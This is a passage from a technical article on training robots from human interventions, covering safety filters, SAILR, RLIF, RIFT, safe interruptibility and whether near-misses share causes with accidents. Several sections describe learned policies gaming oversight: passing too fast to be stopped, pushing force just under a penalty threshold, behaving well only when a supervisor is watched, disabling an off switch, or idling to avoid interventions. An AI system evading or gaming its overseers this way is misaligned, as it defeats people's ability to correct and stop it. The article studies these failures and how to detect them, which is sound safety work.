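rounded up. The acceptable volume is the builder's guess at how much variation the person would tolerate. Suppose the square has an area of 64 and the person would accept anything within a circle of radius 0.1, which has an area of 0.031. Each correction removes at least half, so 11 are enough. The guarantee weakens as weights are added. For a simulated arm with five weights, the formula gives 69 corrections with Xie and colleagues' settings, though in practice 25 to 30 were enough.

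If the starting square contains no suitable constraint, the set of remaining candidates shrinks towards the square's edge. After the maximum number of corrections, the software checks whether its latest estimate is very close to the edge and, if so, reports that probably no candidate fits. The builder can then widen the range of the weights or add a quantity missing from the formula, such as the direction of the blade.

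Xie and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm that had to pour water into a sink while carrying a watering pot past it. Fifteen people each taught the arm five times by pushing it, with the nozzle sealed so that mistakes spilled nothing. The arm succeeded in 84.0% of trials, and the successful ones took 6.88 corrections on average. Success meant that more than 50 g of water landed in the sink, so the success rate doesn't measure how much landed elsewhere.

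Wrong corrections were the main cause of failure across the user studies. A wrong correction can rule out the right constraint, and later corrections never restore it. The method also learns only the parts of a limit that the task reaches. In a game where people taught a drone to fly through a gate, every target was above the gate, so the drone learned where the top edge was but not the bottom. A kitchen arm that always approaches from the left could likewise learn a limit for that side only.

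### Learning from a stop button

An emergency stop gives no direction. In *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023) model how a supervisor decides to press it:

P(stop) = 1 − e^(−α × D)

D is the total danger the supervisor expects from the robot's current policy, with later danger discounted as in a safety critic. α measures how cautious the supervisor is. With α = 1, the supervisor stops the robot 10% of the time when the expected danger is 0.1, and 95% of the time when it is 3.

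The robot starts with a broad range of guesses about where the danger lies, then gives more weight to guesses under which the observed stops and the runs without stops are likely. In a simulated world with five hazards, 100 rounds of feedback raised the robot's total reward to about five times that of the best robot trained without feedback. The supervisor in this simulation was a program that used the formula itself, which made the problem easier than it would be with a person.

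To check the formula against people, Poletti and colleagues asked 100 volunteers whether and when they would stop a robot in recorded videos. In three of the four videos whose results they plot, the typical time volunteers chose was close to the formula's for at least one value of the discount. This is modest support for the formula, because they tried several discount values. Choosing a moment in a recording is also easier than reacting to a moving arm.

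For some hazards, the builder can write a safety rule but can't directly measure the conditions in it. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from rules written by experts and trains a network to recognise the concepts in them from images. Suppose a rule forbids holding a knife while pointing it at a person. If the network gives the two conditions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the system multiplies them and gets a 72% chance of a violation. An engineer can see which condition caused an alarm. Ye and colleagues report that the learned concepts also worked in new tasks with the same kinds of danger.

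### Filters inside a world model

A *world model* is a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how an action will change it. A *latent safety filter* uses these predictions to check proposed actions. Many such filters rely on *reachability*, which concerns whether the robot can still avoid a failure if it does its best from now on:

V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of V(s′) }

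The margin h(s) is negative when the robot has already failed. V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it always chooses the best action. In the earlier case, where the blade is 5 cm from a hand but needs 7.5 cm to stop, the margin is +5 cm but V is −2.5 cm. A safety critic instead estimates how likely contact is under the policy the robot actually follows.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies this to an arm handling an open bag of sweets. The researchers hand-labelled the images that showed a spill. A distance sensor could not have supplied these labels, which is the main reason to choose this kind of model. When a person controlling the arm lifted the closed end of the bag too fast, the value fell below the threshold and the filter overrode the movement. The same filter also worked with two learned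 policies, since it checks the proposed action regardless of its source.

A filter of this kind usually has one built-in definition of failure. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter that takes an image of what to avoid, supplied while the robot is running. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tried written instructions such as "avoid the milk box". They took their labels from distances in a simulator and tested each filter in 50 scenes per task. "Exact positions" means the filter received the simulator's data instead of camera images.

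| Task | Filter | Runs with a collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | None | 76% | 100% |
| | Exact positions | 46% | 60% |
| | Cameras | 46% | 40% |
| Wiping a table | None | 84% | 62% |
| | Exact positions | 48% | 9% |
| | Cameras | 72% | 6% |

The filters reduced collisions, but they also greatly reduced the amount of work completed. Even with exact positions, almost half of the runs ended in a collision, so better cameras alone would not fix the problem.

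Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could replace the simulator's labels. On 250 images of failures and 250 harmless ones, the most accurate of eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the failures and 95.2% of the harmless images. Two models labelled every image harmless. Newer models may do better. At Gemini's rates, a log of 1,000 passes, 40 of them dangerous, would produce about 23 correct alarms and 46 false ones. The alarms could help a reviewer decide what to watch first, but the model would label the other 17 dangerous passes as safe.

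Where the labels enter the system also matters. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three designs: training a small classifier on top of a finished world model, including the safety labels in the world model's own training, and training a separate image encoder on the safety labels alone. The classifier is the simplest, but it can't distinguish a knife from a spoon if the world model has discarded the information needed to do so.

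### Rare events and calibration

The kitchen arm records ten states a second, or 18 million in 500 hours. If each of the 70 dangerous takeovers followed 25 dangerous steps, only 1,750 steps were dangerous, or about one in 10,000. A model that calls every step safe would be right 99.99% of the time while missing every danger. Instead of accuracy, a builder should report the share of dangers caught and the number of false alarms per hour. A false alarm rate of 0.1% per step produces 36 alarms an hour.

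Filling half of each batch with dangerous examples, as Kahn and colleagues did with takeovers, forces the network to learn from them, but it inflates the predicted probability of danger. Suppose a model trained this way outputs 0.9 for a pass near a person, when only 4% of real passes are dangerous. An output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the real odds of danger, 0.04/0.96, gives corrected odds of 0.375, or a probability of 27%. The correction matters a great deal if the arm stops whenever the score exceeds a fixed threshold, but little if a planner only ranks possible actions.

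A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often danger occurs. For example, about 20% of the passes it scores at 0.2 should be dangerous. To check this, the builder groups passes by score and compares each group's scores with the reviewers' labels. If 200 passes score about 0.2 and only 10 are dangerous, the scores for that group are four times too high. The passes must come from incidents not used in training, with dangerous and safe passes in the proportions that occur in operation. With only 40 dangerous passes, ten groups would average four dangerous passes each, so two or three broad groups are more realistic.

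A safety critic's score combines how likely an event is with how soon it would happen, so even a perfect critic's score is not a plain probability. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an event that is certain in three steps and an event with an 81% chance of happening in one step both score 0.73. The builder has to measure how often the event follows each score within a fixed period, such as the next two seconds.

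Calibration can also fail when the supervisor changes. Yin and colleagues warn that their predictor learns one operator's threshold and may need recalibrating for someone more or less cautious. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* suggests that operators can also differ in what they react to. Novices stepped in on clear signs, such as the robot stopping, while experts gave it more time and reacted to inefficiency or failure. Adjusting the threshold can correct for general caution, but not for this difference.

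### Testing on a new object, robot or home

Tabbara and colleagues put two objects in front of the arm and set their camera-based filter to avoid one of them. The arm hit that object in 26% of runs when the filter had seen it in training, and in 52% when it hadn't. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) explains that world models add a further risk, because in unfamiliar scenes they can predict futures that would never happen, and a filter may then classify a dangerous action as safe. A partial remedy, similar to ThriftyDAgger's test for unfamiliar states, is to train several copies of the prediction network. Yin and colleagues train five and penalise actions for which the copies' predictions differ.

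Adapting a model to a new robot may not take much data. *WAtcher* (2026) describes a guard for robot arms that its developers adapted to a real arm with ten recorded runs, cut into 258 short segments. They added disturbances to demonstrated movements, labelled each segment by what happened, and had a person check every label. In one simulated scene used for testing, a robot cuts a vegetable, and a person's hand rests on the board only in the hazardous questions. A model could score well on these questions by detecting a hand, without tracking where the knife is going. The kitchen arm's training and test data should therefore include many safe passes with a hand in view.

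Simulation results are also inconclusive. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a set of safety tests for robot arms, found only partial agreement between simulated and real runs. The real scenes matched the simulated ones only roughly, and an operator judged the real runs while software judged the simulated ones. Deng and colleagues tested their automatic intervention system on only one type of robot, at a table. They expect it to recover less reliably from kinds of failure missing from its record of past interventions.

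A fair test of a household robot leaves entire homes out of the training data. If frames from one kitchen appear in both training and test data, the model can succeed by recognising the kitchen. Familiarity with a place can help a lot. For example, the distance between takeovers of Kahn and colleagues' robot on one 1.3 km stretch of pavement rose from 101.2 m to 218.3 m after training on data from that stretch.

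Before a danger model controls anything in a new home, it can score danger in the background while a person supervises the arm. The software records its scores, and reviewers later compare them with their own labels. If the model caught all of 30 independent dangers, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on its miss rate at 10%. If dangerous takeovers were as frequent as in the first home, 70 in 500 hours, collecting 30 would take about 214 hours.

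## Training the robot to avoid interventions

Once a supervisor or a danger model can override the kitchen arm, the builder has to decide how overrides should affect the arm's training. The builder can keep the override permanently and leave it out of the reward. Alternatively, the builder can penalise every override during training, so that the policy learns to avoid triggering it, and then remove it. A third option is to penalise overrides and also keep the override in place.

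The arm can reach the cutlery drawer in 4 seconds by passing the person's hands, or in 6 seconds by a longer route. If a safety filter slows the arm near the hands, the short route takes 5 seconds. With a reward of −1 per second, the short route still scores better than the long one (−5 against −6), so the arm learns to take it and triggers the filter on every trip. If someone later removes the filter, the arm will pass the hands at full speed. Adding a penalty of 2 each time the filter overrides the arm lowers the short route's score to −7, so the arm learns to take the long route. It will keep doing so without the filter if it has stopped learning. If it continues learning after the filter and the penalty are removed, it will return to the short route, which then scores −4.

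Blocking unsafe actions and also penalizing the robot for attempting them is the safest choice, because penalties without blocking never eliminated catastrophes in Saunders and colleagues' games. But some overrides can't stay in place, because a supervisor's time is expensive and a planner that checks every action may need more computing power than a household robot has.

### SAILR and its guarantees

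Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed a system called SAILR for overrides that will later disappear. It relies on a *backup policy*, a controller that is safe but may be useless at the task, such as one that simply brakes. The software scores each proposed action as a safety critic does, except that Q(s, a) assumes the robot will follow the backup policy afterwards. The backup policy takes over if

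Q(s, a) − Q(s, backup) > η

where η is a threshold. If moving a knife forward carries a risk of 8% and braking carries 1%, the difference exceeds a threshold of 5 percentage points and the arm brakes. If the two risks are 91% and 90%, the arm carries on, because the backup policy would hardly help.

After an override, the robot continues under the backup policy, but the learner's record of the run ends. In that record, the proposed action earns −1 and leads to a terminal state, after which there is no further reward. All other rewards must lie between 0 and 1. Otherwise, training could teach the robot to seek overrides. With the kitchen's reward of −1 per second, an arm that triggered an override on its first move would score −1, while one that completed the long trip would score −6.

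Wagener and colleagues prove two guarantees for the learned policy after the override has gone:

lost performance ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × P + ε

risk of the learned policy ≤ risk of the backup policy + ε

Here γ is the discount factor, and P is the discounted chance that the best policy would trigger an override. ε is the gap between the learned policy's score and the best possible score when overrides end the run. If the best way to do the task often triggers overrides, P is large and the robot may never learn it.

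With γ = 0.99, the highest possible score is 100. If P is 2%, the robot loses at most 200 × 0.02 = 4 points, plus ε. If the backup policy's risk is 0.1% and ε is 0.01, the learned policy's risk is at most 1.1%. An ε of 0.01 means that training came within a ten-thousandth of the maximum score, which nobody can normally verify for a neural network. If training came within 1% of the maximum, ε would be 1 and the limit on the risk would exceed 100%. In this simple form, the risk guarantee also requires a threshold of zero and an estimate that never understates the backup policy's risk. A positive threshold η can add up to η/(1 − γ) to the limit, so a threshold of 0.001 could add ten percentage points.

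The guarantees rest on four further assumptions:

- The engineers know in advance which states are unsafe. Nobody would have listed the lamp cord caught on the pitcher.
- A robot that enters an unsafe state stays there and earns nothing more.
- The backup policy is safe from the point where each run starts, though not necessarily from everywhere else.
- Wherever the rule overrides some actions, it allows at least one other.

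Wagener and colleagues showed what can happen when the last assumption fails. They trained a simulated two-legged runner that had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. One override rule, which predicted the height only one step ahead, prevented every violation during training, so the training record alone gave no reason to reject it. But the policy was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. The researchers suspect that the rule sometimes left the runner with no permitted action. In such a state the runner gets the same penalty whatever it does, and the rewards it collects on the way there can outweigh that penalty. Policies trained with a rule that predicted several steps ahead stayed safe without it.

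### Learning from interventions alone

SAILR needs a list of unsafe states and a reward for the task. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) needs neither. The action just before an intervention earns −1, every other action earns 0, and the policy learns only from these rewards. In the paper's example, a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard, whereas a car that learns to avoid the intervention should stay out of such situations.

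The supervisor has to step in at the right moments but doesn't have to be good at the task. Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated experts of varying skill. Some stepped in when the robot's action was clearly worse for the task than their own, and others stepped in at random. The scores are percentages of a reference expert's score.

| Task | Expert's skill | RLIF, well-timed interventions | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
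|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| | 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| | 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 |

With well-timed interventions from the 20% expert, RLIF learned to walk far better than that expert. With a person supervising a real arm, it learned in about 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole with a 100% success rate. It also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate.

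These experts intervened whenever the robot did the task badly, so learning to avoid interventions meant learning the task. But if a supervisor intervenes only when a knife comes near someone's wrist, the robot can't learn from the interventions whether the cutlery reaches the drawer.

### Policies that avoid interventions and do nothing useful

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) describe each policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action, and treat these frequencies as the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat sides. The rate of interventions changes evenly across the solid, so the lowest rate occurs at a single corner, along an edge or over a whole side.

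Suppose the kitchen arm can only take the short route, take the long route or stay parked. If the supervisor stops the arm only on the short route, the rate of interventions is zero for any mixture of taking the long route and staying parked. The arm puts away all the cutlery if it always takes the long route and none if it always stays parked, but training it to avoid interventions gives it no reason to prefer either.

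The *informativeness* of interventions is the degree to which avoiding them also means doing the task. Pronovost and colleagues measure it by the largest difference in task reward between any two policies that have the lowest possible intervention rate. The smaller the difference, the more informative the interventions. In the triangle example, the difference is the full task reward, because the arm can avoid interventions either by staying parked or by taking the long route, which completes the task. If the supervisor also stepped in when the arm stayed parked, only the long route would avoid interventions, and the difference would be zero. Takeovers prompted by stalls are therefore helpful here, although they make interventions a less accurate record of danger.

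Pronovost and colleagues show the problem with a simulated spacecraft that has to land. A program stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. Trained with RLIF, the spacecraft avoided interventions by never going near the ground.

### Staying close to a prior policy

Their remedy, RIFT, starts from a *prior policy*, usually one trained on demonstrations, that does the task imperfectly. Training minimises

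interventions + ω × departure from the prior policy

where ω sets the price of departing from it. For a single choice between routes, the new probability of each option is proportional to its prior probability × e^(−p/ω), where p is the chance that the option leads to an intervention. Suppose the supervisor stops every trip on the short route.

| | Prior policy | Avoiding interventions only | RIFT, ω = 0.1 | RIFT, ω = 1 |
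|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 60% | 0% | under 0.01% | 36% |
| Long route | 30% | 50% | 75% | 48% |
| Parked | 10% | 50% | 25% | 16% |

RLIF's learning algorithm favours variety when rewards are equal, so it splits its choices evenly between the two permitted options. RIFT keeps the prior policy's preference for doing the job. A high ω is dangerous because the arm still passes the person's hands on more than a third of its trips, as the last column shows. Pronovost and colleagues prove that the best policy under RIFT's objective never causes more interventions than the prior policy, but their proof doesn't cover dangers the supervisor doesn't react to.

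They compared the methods on the lander, measuring how often it landed successfully with no supervisor.

| Supervision during training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate interventions | 62% | 99% |
| Interventions 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Interventions 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Supervisor misses 99% of the steps that call for an intervention | 20% | 95% |
| Needless intervention in 90% of runs | 67% | 91% |
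| Needless intervention in 99% of runs | 59% | 61% |

The gap is large, but the test put RLIF at a disadvantage. An intervention ended the run, whereas operators in Luo and colleagues' work could take over for a few steps and add useful movements to the data. The supervisor was also a program throughout. RIFT depends on its prior policy, and success stayed near 50% when Pronovost and colleagues used one with no information beyond the interventions. When the override rules covered only the horizontal direction, some of RIFT's landers crashed into the ground, which the rules didn't guard against.

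RIFT also can't treat an override as a terminal state, as SAILR does, because it needs a balance between the interventions and the prior policy. When an override is terminal, the learner receives the penalty and loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. If that future reward is 50, losing it matters far more than the −1 penalty. SAILR's guarantees require a loss this large. Even with the penalty set to zero, Pronovost and colleagues found that terminal overrides taught the lander to avoid interventions at the expense of landing. They therefore record the run as cut short and count the estimated value of the next state as if the run had continued.

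Builders of real robots often keep a task reward instead. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe RLIF and similar methods as limited to simulation or simple real tasks. Their own system, SiLRI, gives a real arm a reward of 10 for finishing the task and −0.05 for every other step. It keeps the policy close to the operator's corrections where they are consistent and lets it depart from them where they vary. It reached 90% success in at most half the time that HIL-SERL needed. This reward discourages the arm from staying still to avoid interventions, but it doesn't measure danger.

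### Making a safety filter trigger less often

Industrial safety filters raise a similar question, because every time a filter makes the robot brake in an emergency, it wastes time and can startle people. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) use a filter that calculates everywhere the robot and the person could reach in the next moments. The filter allows a step only if the robot could still stop afterwards without its reachable region overlapping the person's.

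The usual way to reduce braking is to penalize the robot by a fixed amount each time the filter acts. In a simulated navigation task, Thumm and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while at 0.1 the robot avoided triggering the filter above all else and its performance collapsed. The right value lies in between, and a builder would have to search for it again for every task.

Their alternative is to check the whole action before the robot starts it. If the action might lead to emergency braking, the software either tries random replacements until one passes or shortens the movement so that it ends at a safe point. In a simulation of a six-jointed arm reaching past a moving person, both methods cut emergency braking from 2.5% of steps to about 0.25%. Random replacement did not reduce performance, and shortening reduced it slightly. Another method, which automatically adjusts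 the penalty to meet a quota of stops, failed to learn this task well. Parma and colleagues' 2026 controller reduces interruptions by predicting the gap to the person less pessimistically.

The person in Thumm and colleagues' simulation replayed recorded movements and so never reacted to the arm. The extra check changed the policy's actions, so a fall in emergency stops is no evidence that the policy itself became safer. If someone removed both layers, the arm might carry out the actions the policy had been proposing all along.

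### Avoiding the signal instead of the danger

The robot is penalized for recorded events, such as a button press or a force reading, and it can reduce those events without reducing danger. If the penalty applies only above 140 N, pressing on a person's hand with 139 N brings no penalty. If pressing harder also saves time, training will increase the force towards the limit.

The robot can also avoid a takeover by moving too fast for the person to intervene. In the earlier example, the person needed 0.7 seconds to react after noticing the knife, so a pass that is over in half a second never leads to a takeover. Training that penalises only takeovers will therefore favour a fast pass over a slow one, even though the fast pass is more dangerous.

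The arm may also learn to be careful only when a supervisor is present. This can happen if the camera image shows whether the supervisor is standing by the button and penalties occur only when someone is there. Ordinary training exploits any pattern that predicts the reward, so the arm can learn this behavior without any intent to deceive. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning programs, treats the absent supervisor as a separate problem.

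Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, distinguish two ways a learner can escape overrides. It can move to situations with less oversight, for example by hiding or disabling an off switch, or it can choose actions that don't trigger the override in its current situation. Examples of the second are the pass that is too fast to interrupt and the run along the edge of the screen that exploited a gap in the Road Runner Blocker.

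### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong ask how to stop a learner from learning to avoid interventions. They imagine a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. Half of the outdoor trips then earn nothing, which brings their average down to 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry.

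A learner is *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, it ends up with the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Such a learner has no reason to prevent or seek interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy, so that the interruption doesn't count as a feature of the task.

Whether a robot learns to avoid interruptions depends on how its algorithm updates its value estimates. Q-learning adds the reward to the discounted value of the best next action. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the next action the robot actually takes. Suppose the best next action is worth 10, but a supervisor forces the robot to take one worth 2. With a discount of 0.9 and no immediate reward, Q-learning computes a value of 9 for the step before the interruption, and Sarsa computes 1.8. A robot trained with Sarsa therefore learns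 to avoid places where people interrupt it, while one trained with Q-learning doesn't.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a small change makes Sarsa so too. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) takes up the case of several robots that people can interrupt independently. Langlois and Everitt later sorted the algorithms by what they learn when something changes their actions:

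| Learning algorithm | Effect of overrides on the learned policy |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | None |
| Sarsa, updated with the action the policy would have chosen | None |
| Sarsa, updated with the executed action | Avoids situations where later overrides would cost reward |
| Evolution strategies, which vary whole policies and keep what scores well | Avoids those situations and also adapts its actions to escape the override |

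The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. It also requires that interruptions leave the robot enough chances to explore, so some presses of the button must have no effect at first, although the share that work rises towards 100%. These conditions don't suit a kitchen, where a robot can't return to the state before an injury and nobody would accept an emergency stop designed to fail sometimes.

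Safe interruptibility also depends on a correct reward. The kitchen arm's reward favours the short route, so a safely interruptible arm would still prefer that route after any number of overrides. This is tolerable only if the override stays in place permanently. SAILR and RLIF are meant to change the preference by including overrides in the reward. Forced actions alone don't change which behaviour Q-learning favours, but a −1 in the reward can, so choosing Q-learning doesn't prevent a robot from learning to avoid interventions if its builder also penalises them. A partial solution is to penalise the danger that reviewers find in recordings, whether or not anyone pressed a button. The arm then gains nothing by evading the supervisor unless it also evades the cameras.

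### Measurements that would reveal the problem

A falling rate of interventions can mean that the robot has become safer, idler or better at avoiding its supervisor. These measurements help to tell the difference:

| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Dangers that reviewers find in randomly chosen recordings | They fall much more slowly than interventions |
| Dangerous actions that the policy proposes, before any filter | They stay frequent while executed ones become rare |
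| Margins to each force and distance limit | Readings pile up just inside the limit |
| Speed close to people | It rises as takeovers fall |
| Tasks completed per hour | They fall along with interventions |
| Time spent where the supervisor or cameras can't see | It increases during training |
| Matched runs with the supervisor present and absent | The robot behaves differently |
| Runs without the override, in simulation or with a dummy blade | Violations return |

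Suppose that penalising takeovers cuts them from 900 to 90 per 500 hours. Reviewers judged 40 of 1,000 passes near a person to be dangerous before the change, and 36 of 1,000 after it. Takeovers have fallen by 90% but dangerous passes by only 10%, a drop that could easily be chance. Most of the fall in takeovers therefore doesn't reflect safer behaviour.

The reviewers must not use the force readings or danger model that supplied the penalty, because the arm may have learned to exploit errors in either during training.

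Comparing a robot's behavior with and without a supervisor takes many trials. *Parenting* (2019) describes such a test in a small simulated world. With the supervisor gone, the program behaved as well as before in 96 of 100 trials and ran into a wall in the other four. At that failure rate, a test of only 20 trials would have a 44% chance of missing the fault, and about 75 trials would be needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

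## Whether near-misses and accidents have the same causes

If the kitchen arm has fewer near-misses after training, its builder will expect it to injure fewer people. That expectation assumes that precursor events are far more frequent than accidents and have the same causes, so removing the causes of precursor events also prevents accidents. The difference in frequency is easy to show, at least for hazards as a whole, but safety researchers have argued since the 1930s about whether the causes are the same.

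### Heinrich's triangle

Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, traces the argument to Herbert Heinrich, who worked in the American insurance industry. In 1931, Heinrich estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety engineers usually draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Frank Bird later analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies. For each serious injury, he found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents with no visible damage. A West German estimate was 70,000 near-accidents per death.

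The ratios vary so much because they depend on the kind of work. Wright points out that railway maintenance workers tend to have either a near-miss or a fatal accident, with little in between. Yorio and Moore (2018) note in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* that Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check his figures.

Heinrich also claimed that major injuries, minor injuries and harmless accidents had the same main causes. The evidence was a chart of 50,000 accidents, each with a single cause. Heinrich apparently assigned all the causes alone, and nobody tested whether a second person would have chosen the same ones. Later editions of the book left out the chart without explanation. The 1980 edition, co-written by Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos, rejected the claim, noting that electricity caused 13% of deaths and permanent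 total disabilities but a negligible share of lesser injuries.

### A stable ratio is not a shared cause

Wright argues that much of the dispute confuses the claim that minor and major events have the same causes with the claim that the ratio between them stays the same, though either can be true without the other.

The ratio of near-misses to accidents does not show whether they have the same causes. Suppose a kitchen robot arm drops 300 forks for every person it scalds with soup. Both numbers grow with the hours it works, so the ratio stays at 300 to 1. Yet better gripper pads would prevent the drops but not the scalds, which happen when soup spills as the arm brakes. Now suppose a slow camera causes the arm both to pass too close to people with a knife and to cut them. If the owner buys blunter knives, there will be fewer cuts but just as many close passes, so the ratio will change even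 though both still have the same cause.

Counts of accidents therefore can't settle whether causes are shared, but they show that minor and severe harm can follow different trends. According to figures in the 1980 edition, the rate of injuries in the United States fell by 80% over 40 years, while the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities fell by 67%, so the share of injuries that were this severe rose by about two thirds.

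Wright cites a 1993 analysis by Tinline and a co-author, who found no correlation at chemical plants between chemical leaks and injuries that kept people off work. At one Dutch plant, nearly all such injuries happened during activities like walking around and using the stairs. A plant could therefore halve its injuries by fitting handrails and still have the same risk of an explosion.

### Comparing causes directly

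Wright tested the shared-cause claim on 240 incidents at one British railway company. She sorted them by severity into deaths and injuries, damage, and near-misses, and assigned causes to each incident from a list of 21. Only three causes differed significantly in frequency between the severity levels: training, procedures, and errors due to lack of knowledge. Wright calls this "qualified support" for shared causes.

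The support is limited, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. Wright assigned 750 causes in total, so each type of cause appeared only about 36 times on average across all three groups, and the test could have missed moderate differences. The incidents also came from formal inquiries, investigations and voluntary reports, which vary in depth. For example, investigators may simply examine training and procedures more closely after a death.

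In a later test, *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) examined only one kind of event, trains passing a red signal on Dutch railways. It found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near-misses. A driver can miss a red signal for the same reason whether the line ahead is empty or occupied, and the position of any other train determines how bad the outcome is.

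This fits a proposal by the safety researcher Andrew Hale, whom Wright discusses, to replace the single triangle with a separate one for each type of event. Hale would expect near-misses and accidents to share causes only where the near-miss could have become serious. By this rule, a knife that passes close to a wrist is evidence about cuts, but a misplaced fork is not evidence about any injury.

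### Near-misses that predict deaths of another kind

Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, tested whether events at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next, using records from 27,466 American mines between 2000 and 2012. The table shows how much each additional event raised the chance of a fatal accident.

| Event in the previous year | Unadjusted | Adjusted for hours worked |
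|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | 8% | 2% |
| Injury without lost or restricted days | 19% | 1% (not significant) |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 10% | 1% (not significant) |
| Permanently disabling injury | 563% | 37% |

Large mines have more near-misses, injuries and deaths, so the column adjusted for mine size is more informative. After that adjustment, near-misses still predict deaths slightly, but ordinary injuries don't.

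The near-misses and deaths in mines mostly had different immediate causes. Roof falls made up 73% of near-misses and 9% of deaths. Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors, accounted for 29% of deaths and only 0.4% of near-misses. The reporting rules probably explain much of this gap. Yorio and Moore's list of events that mines must report includes any unplanned roof fall but not a truck that narrowly misses someone.

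Near-misses may have predicted deaths because badly run mines have more of both. The number of near-misses can therefore help an inspector choose which mine to inspect, but not what to repair there. If the near-misses are roof falls and the deaths are truck collisions, stronger roofs won't prevent the deaths. Similarly, a builder can't tell from the number of near-misses in a robot's log what to change to prevent accidents.

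### Cars that record their own near-crashes

In the 100-Car Study, researchers put cameras and sensors in 100 cars and recorded people's ordinary driving for a year. This is called a *naturalistic driving study*. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, used the recordings to ask whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes. They defined a crash as any contact that measurably transferred energy, and a near-crash as an event in which someone avoided a crash by a rapid manoeuvre close to the vehicle's limits.

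The recordings contained 69 crashes and about 760 near-crashes, or 11 near-crashes for each crash. Drivers who had more near-crashes also had more crashes, with each additional near-crash multiplying the expected number of crashes by 1.23. Crashes had an average of 2.04 contributing factors, such as drowsiness or an icy road, and near-crashes had 2.14. The averages differed significantly only in conflicts with the vehicle ahead, where crashes had more factors.

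Crashes and near-crashes differed most clearly in how often drivers reacted, which was in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since an event without an evasive manoeuvre can't be a near-crash. Guo and colleagues don't count a driver's reaction as a risk factor, so they found no evidence that the causes differed.

They also compared estimates of each factor's risk from crashes alone with estimates from crashes and near-crashes together. The combined data gave more precise estimates, but the estimated risk was always lower. An invented example shows how this can happen. The *odds ratio* in the last column is the odds that a driver was tired during the event, divided by the same odds during ordinary driving.

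| Recordings | Driver tired | Driver alert | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 10 | 90 | – |
| Crashes | 24 | 36 | 6.0 |
| Near-crashes | 120 | 480 | 2.3 |
| Crashes and near-crashes together | 144 | 516 | 2.5 |

Tired drivers react late, so more of their dangerous moments end in crashes and fewer in near-crashes. Near-crashes are ten times as numerous as crashes here, so they dominate the combined estimate, which understates the danger of tiredness by more than half. Guo and colleagues therefore treat that estimate as a lower bound.

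The same bias affects a log of interventions, probably more strongly. A takeover enters the log only if the supervisor reacts. Anything that prevents a reaction, such as poor light, a long shift or a robot arm that blocks the view of the gripper, will therefore look less dangerous in the log than it is, and may not appear at all if it prevents nearly every reaction.

### The case against near-crashes

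In *Naturalistic Driving Events*, Knipling objects that the 100-Car Study compared near-crashes mostly with minor bumps. Only 12 of the 69 crashes were serious enough for a police report, and five caused injuries. Even so, crashes and near-crashes differed in what set them off. The correlation between their distributions across 54 categories of triggering event, such as an object in the road, was only 0.18. Single-vehicle events made up 54% of crashes but 8% of near-crashes.

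The contrast is greater for serious accidents. Knipling compared near-events recorded in trucks, almost none of which were crashes, with investigated truck crashes that injured or killed someone.

| | Near-events | Serious crashes |
|---|---|---|
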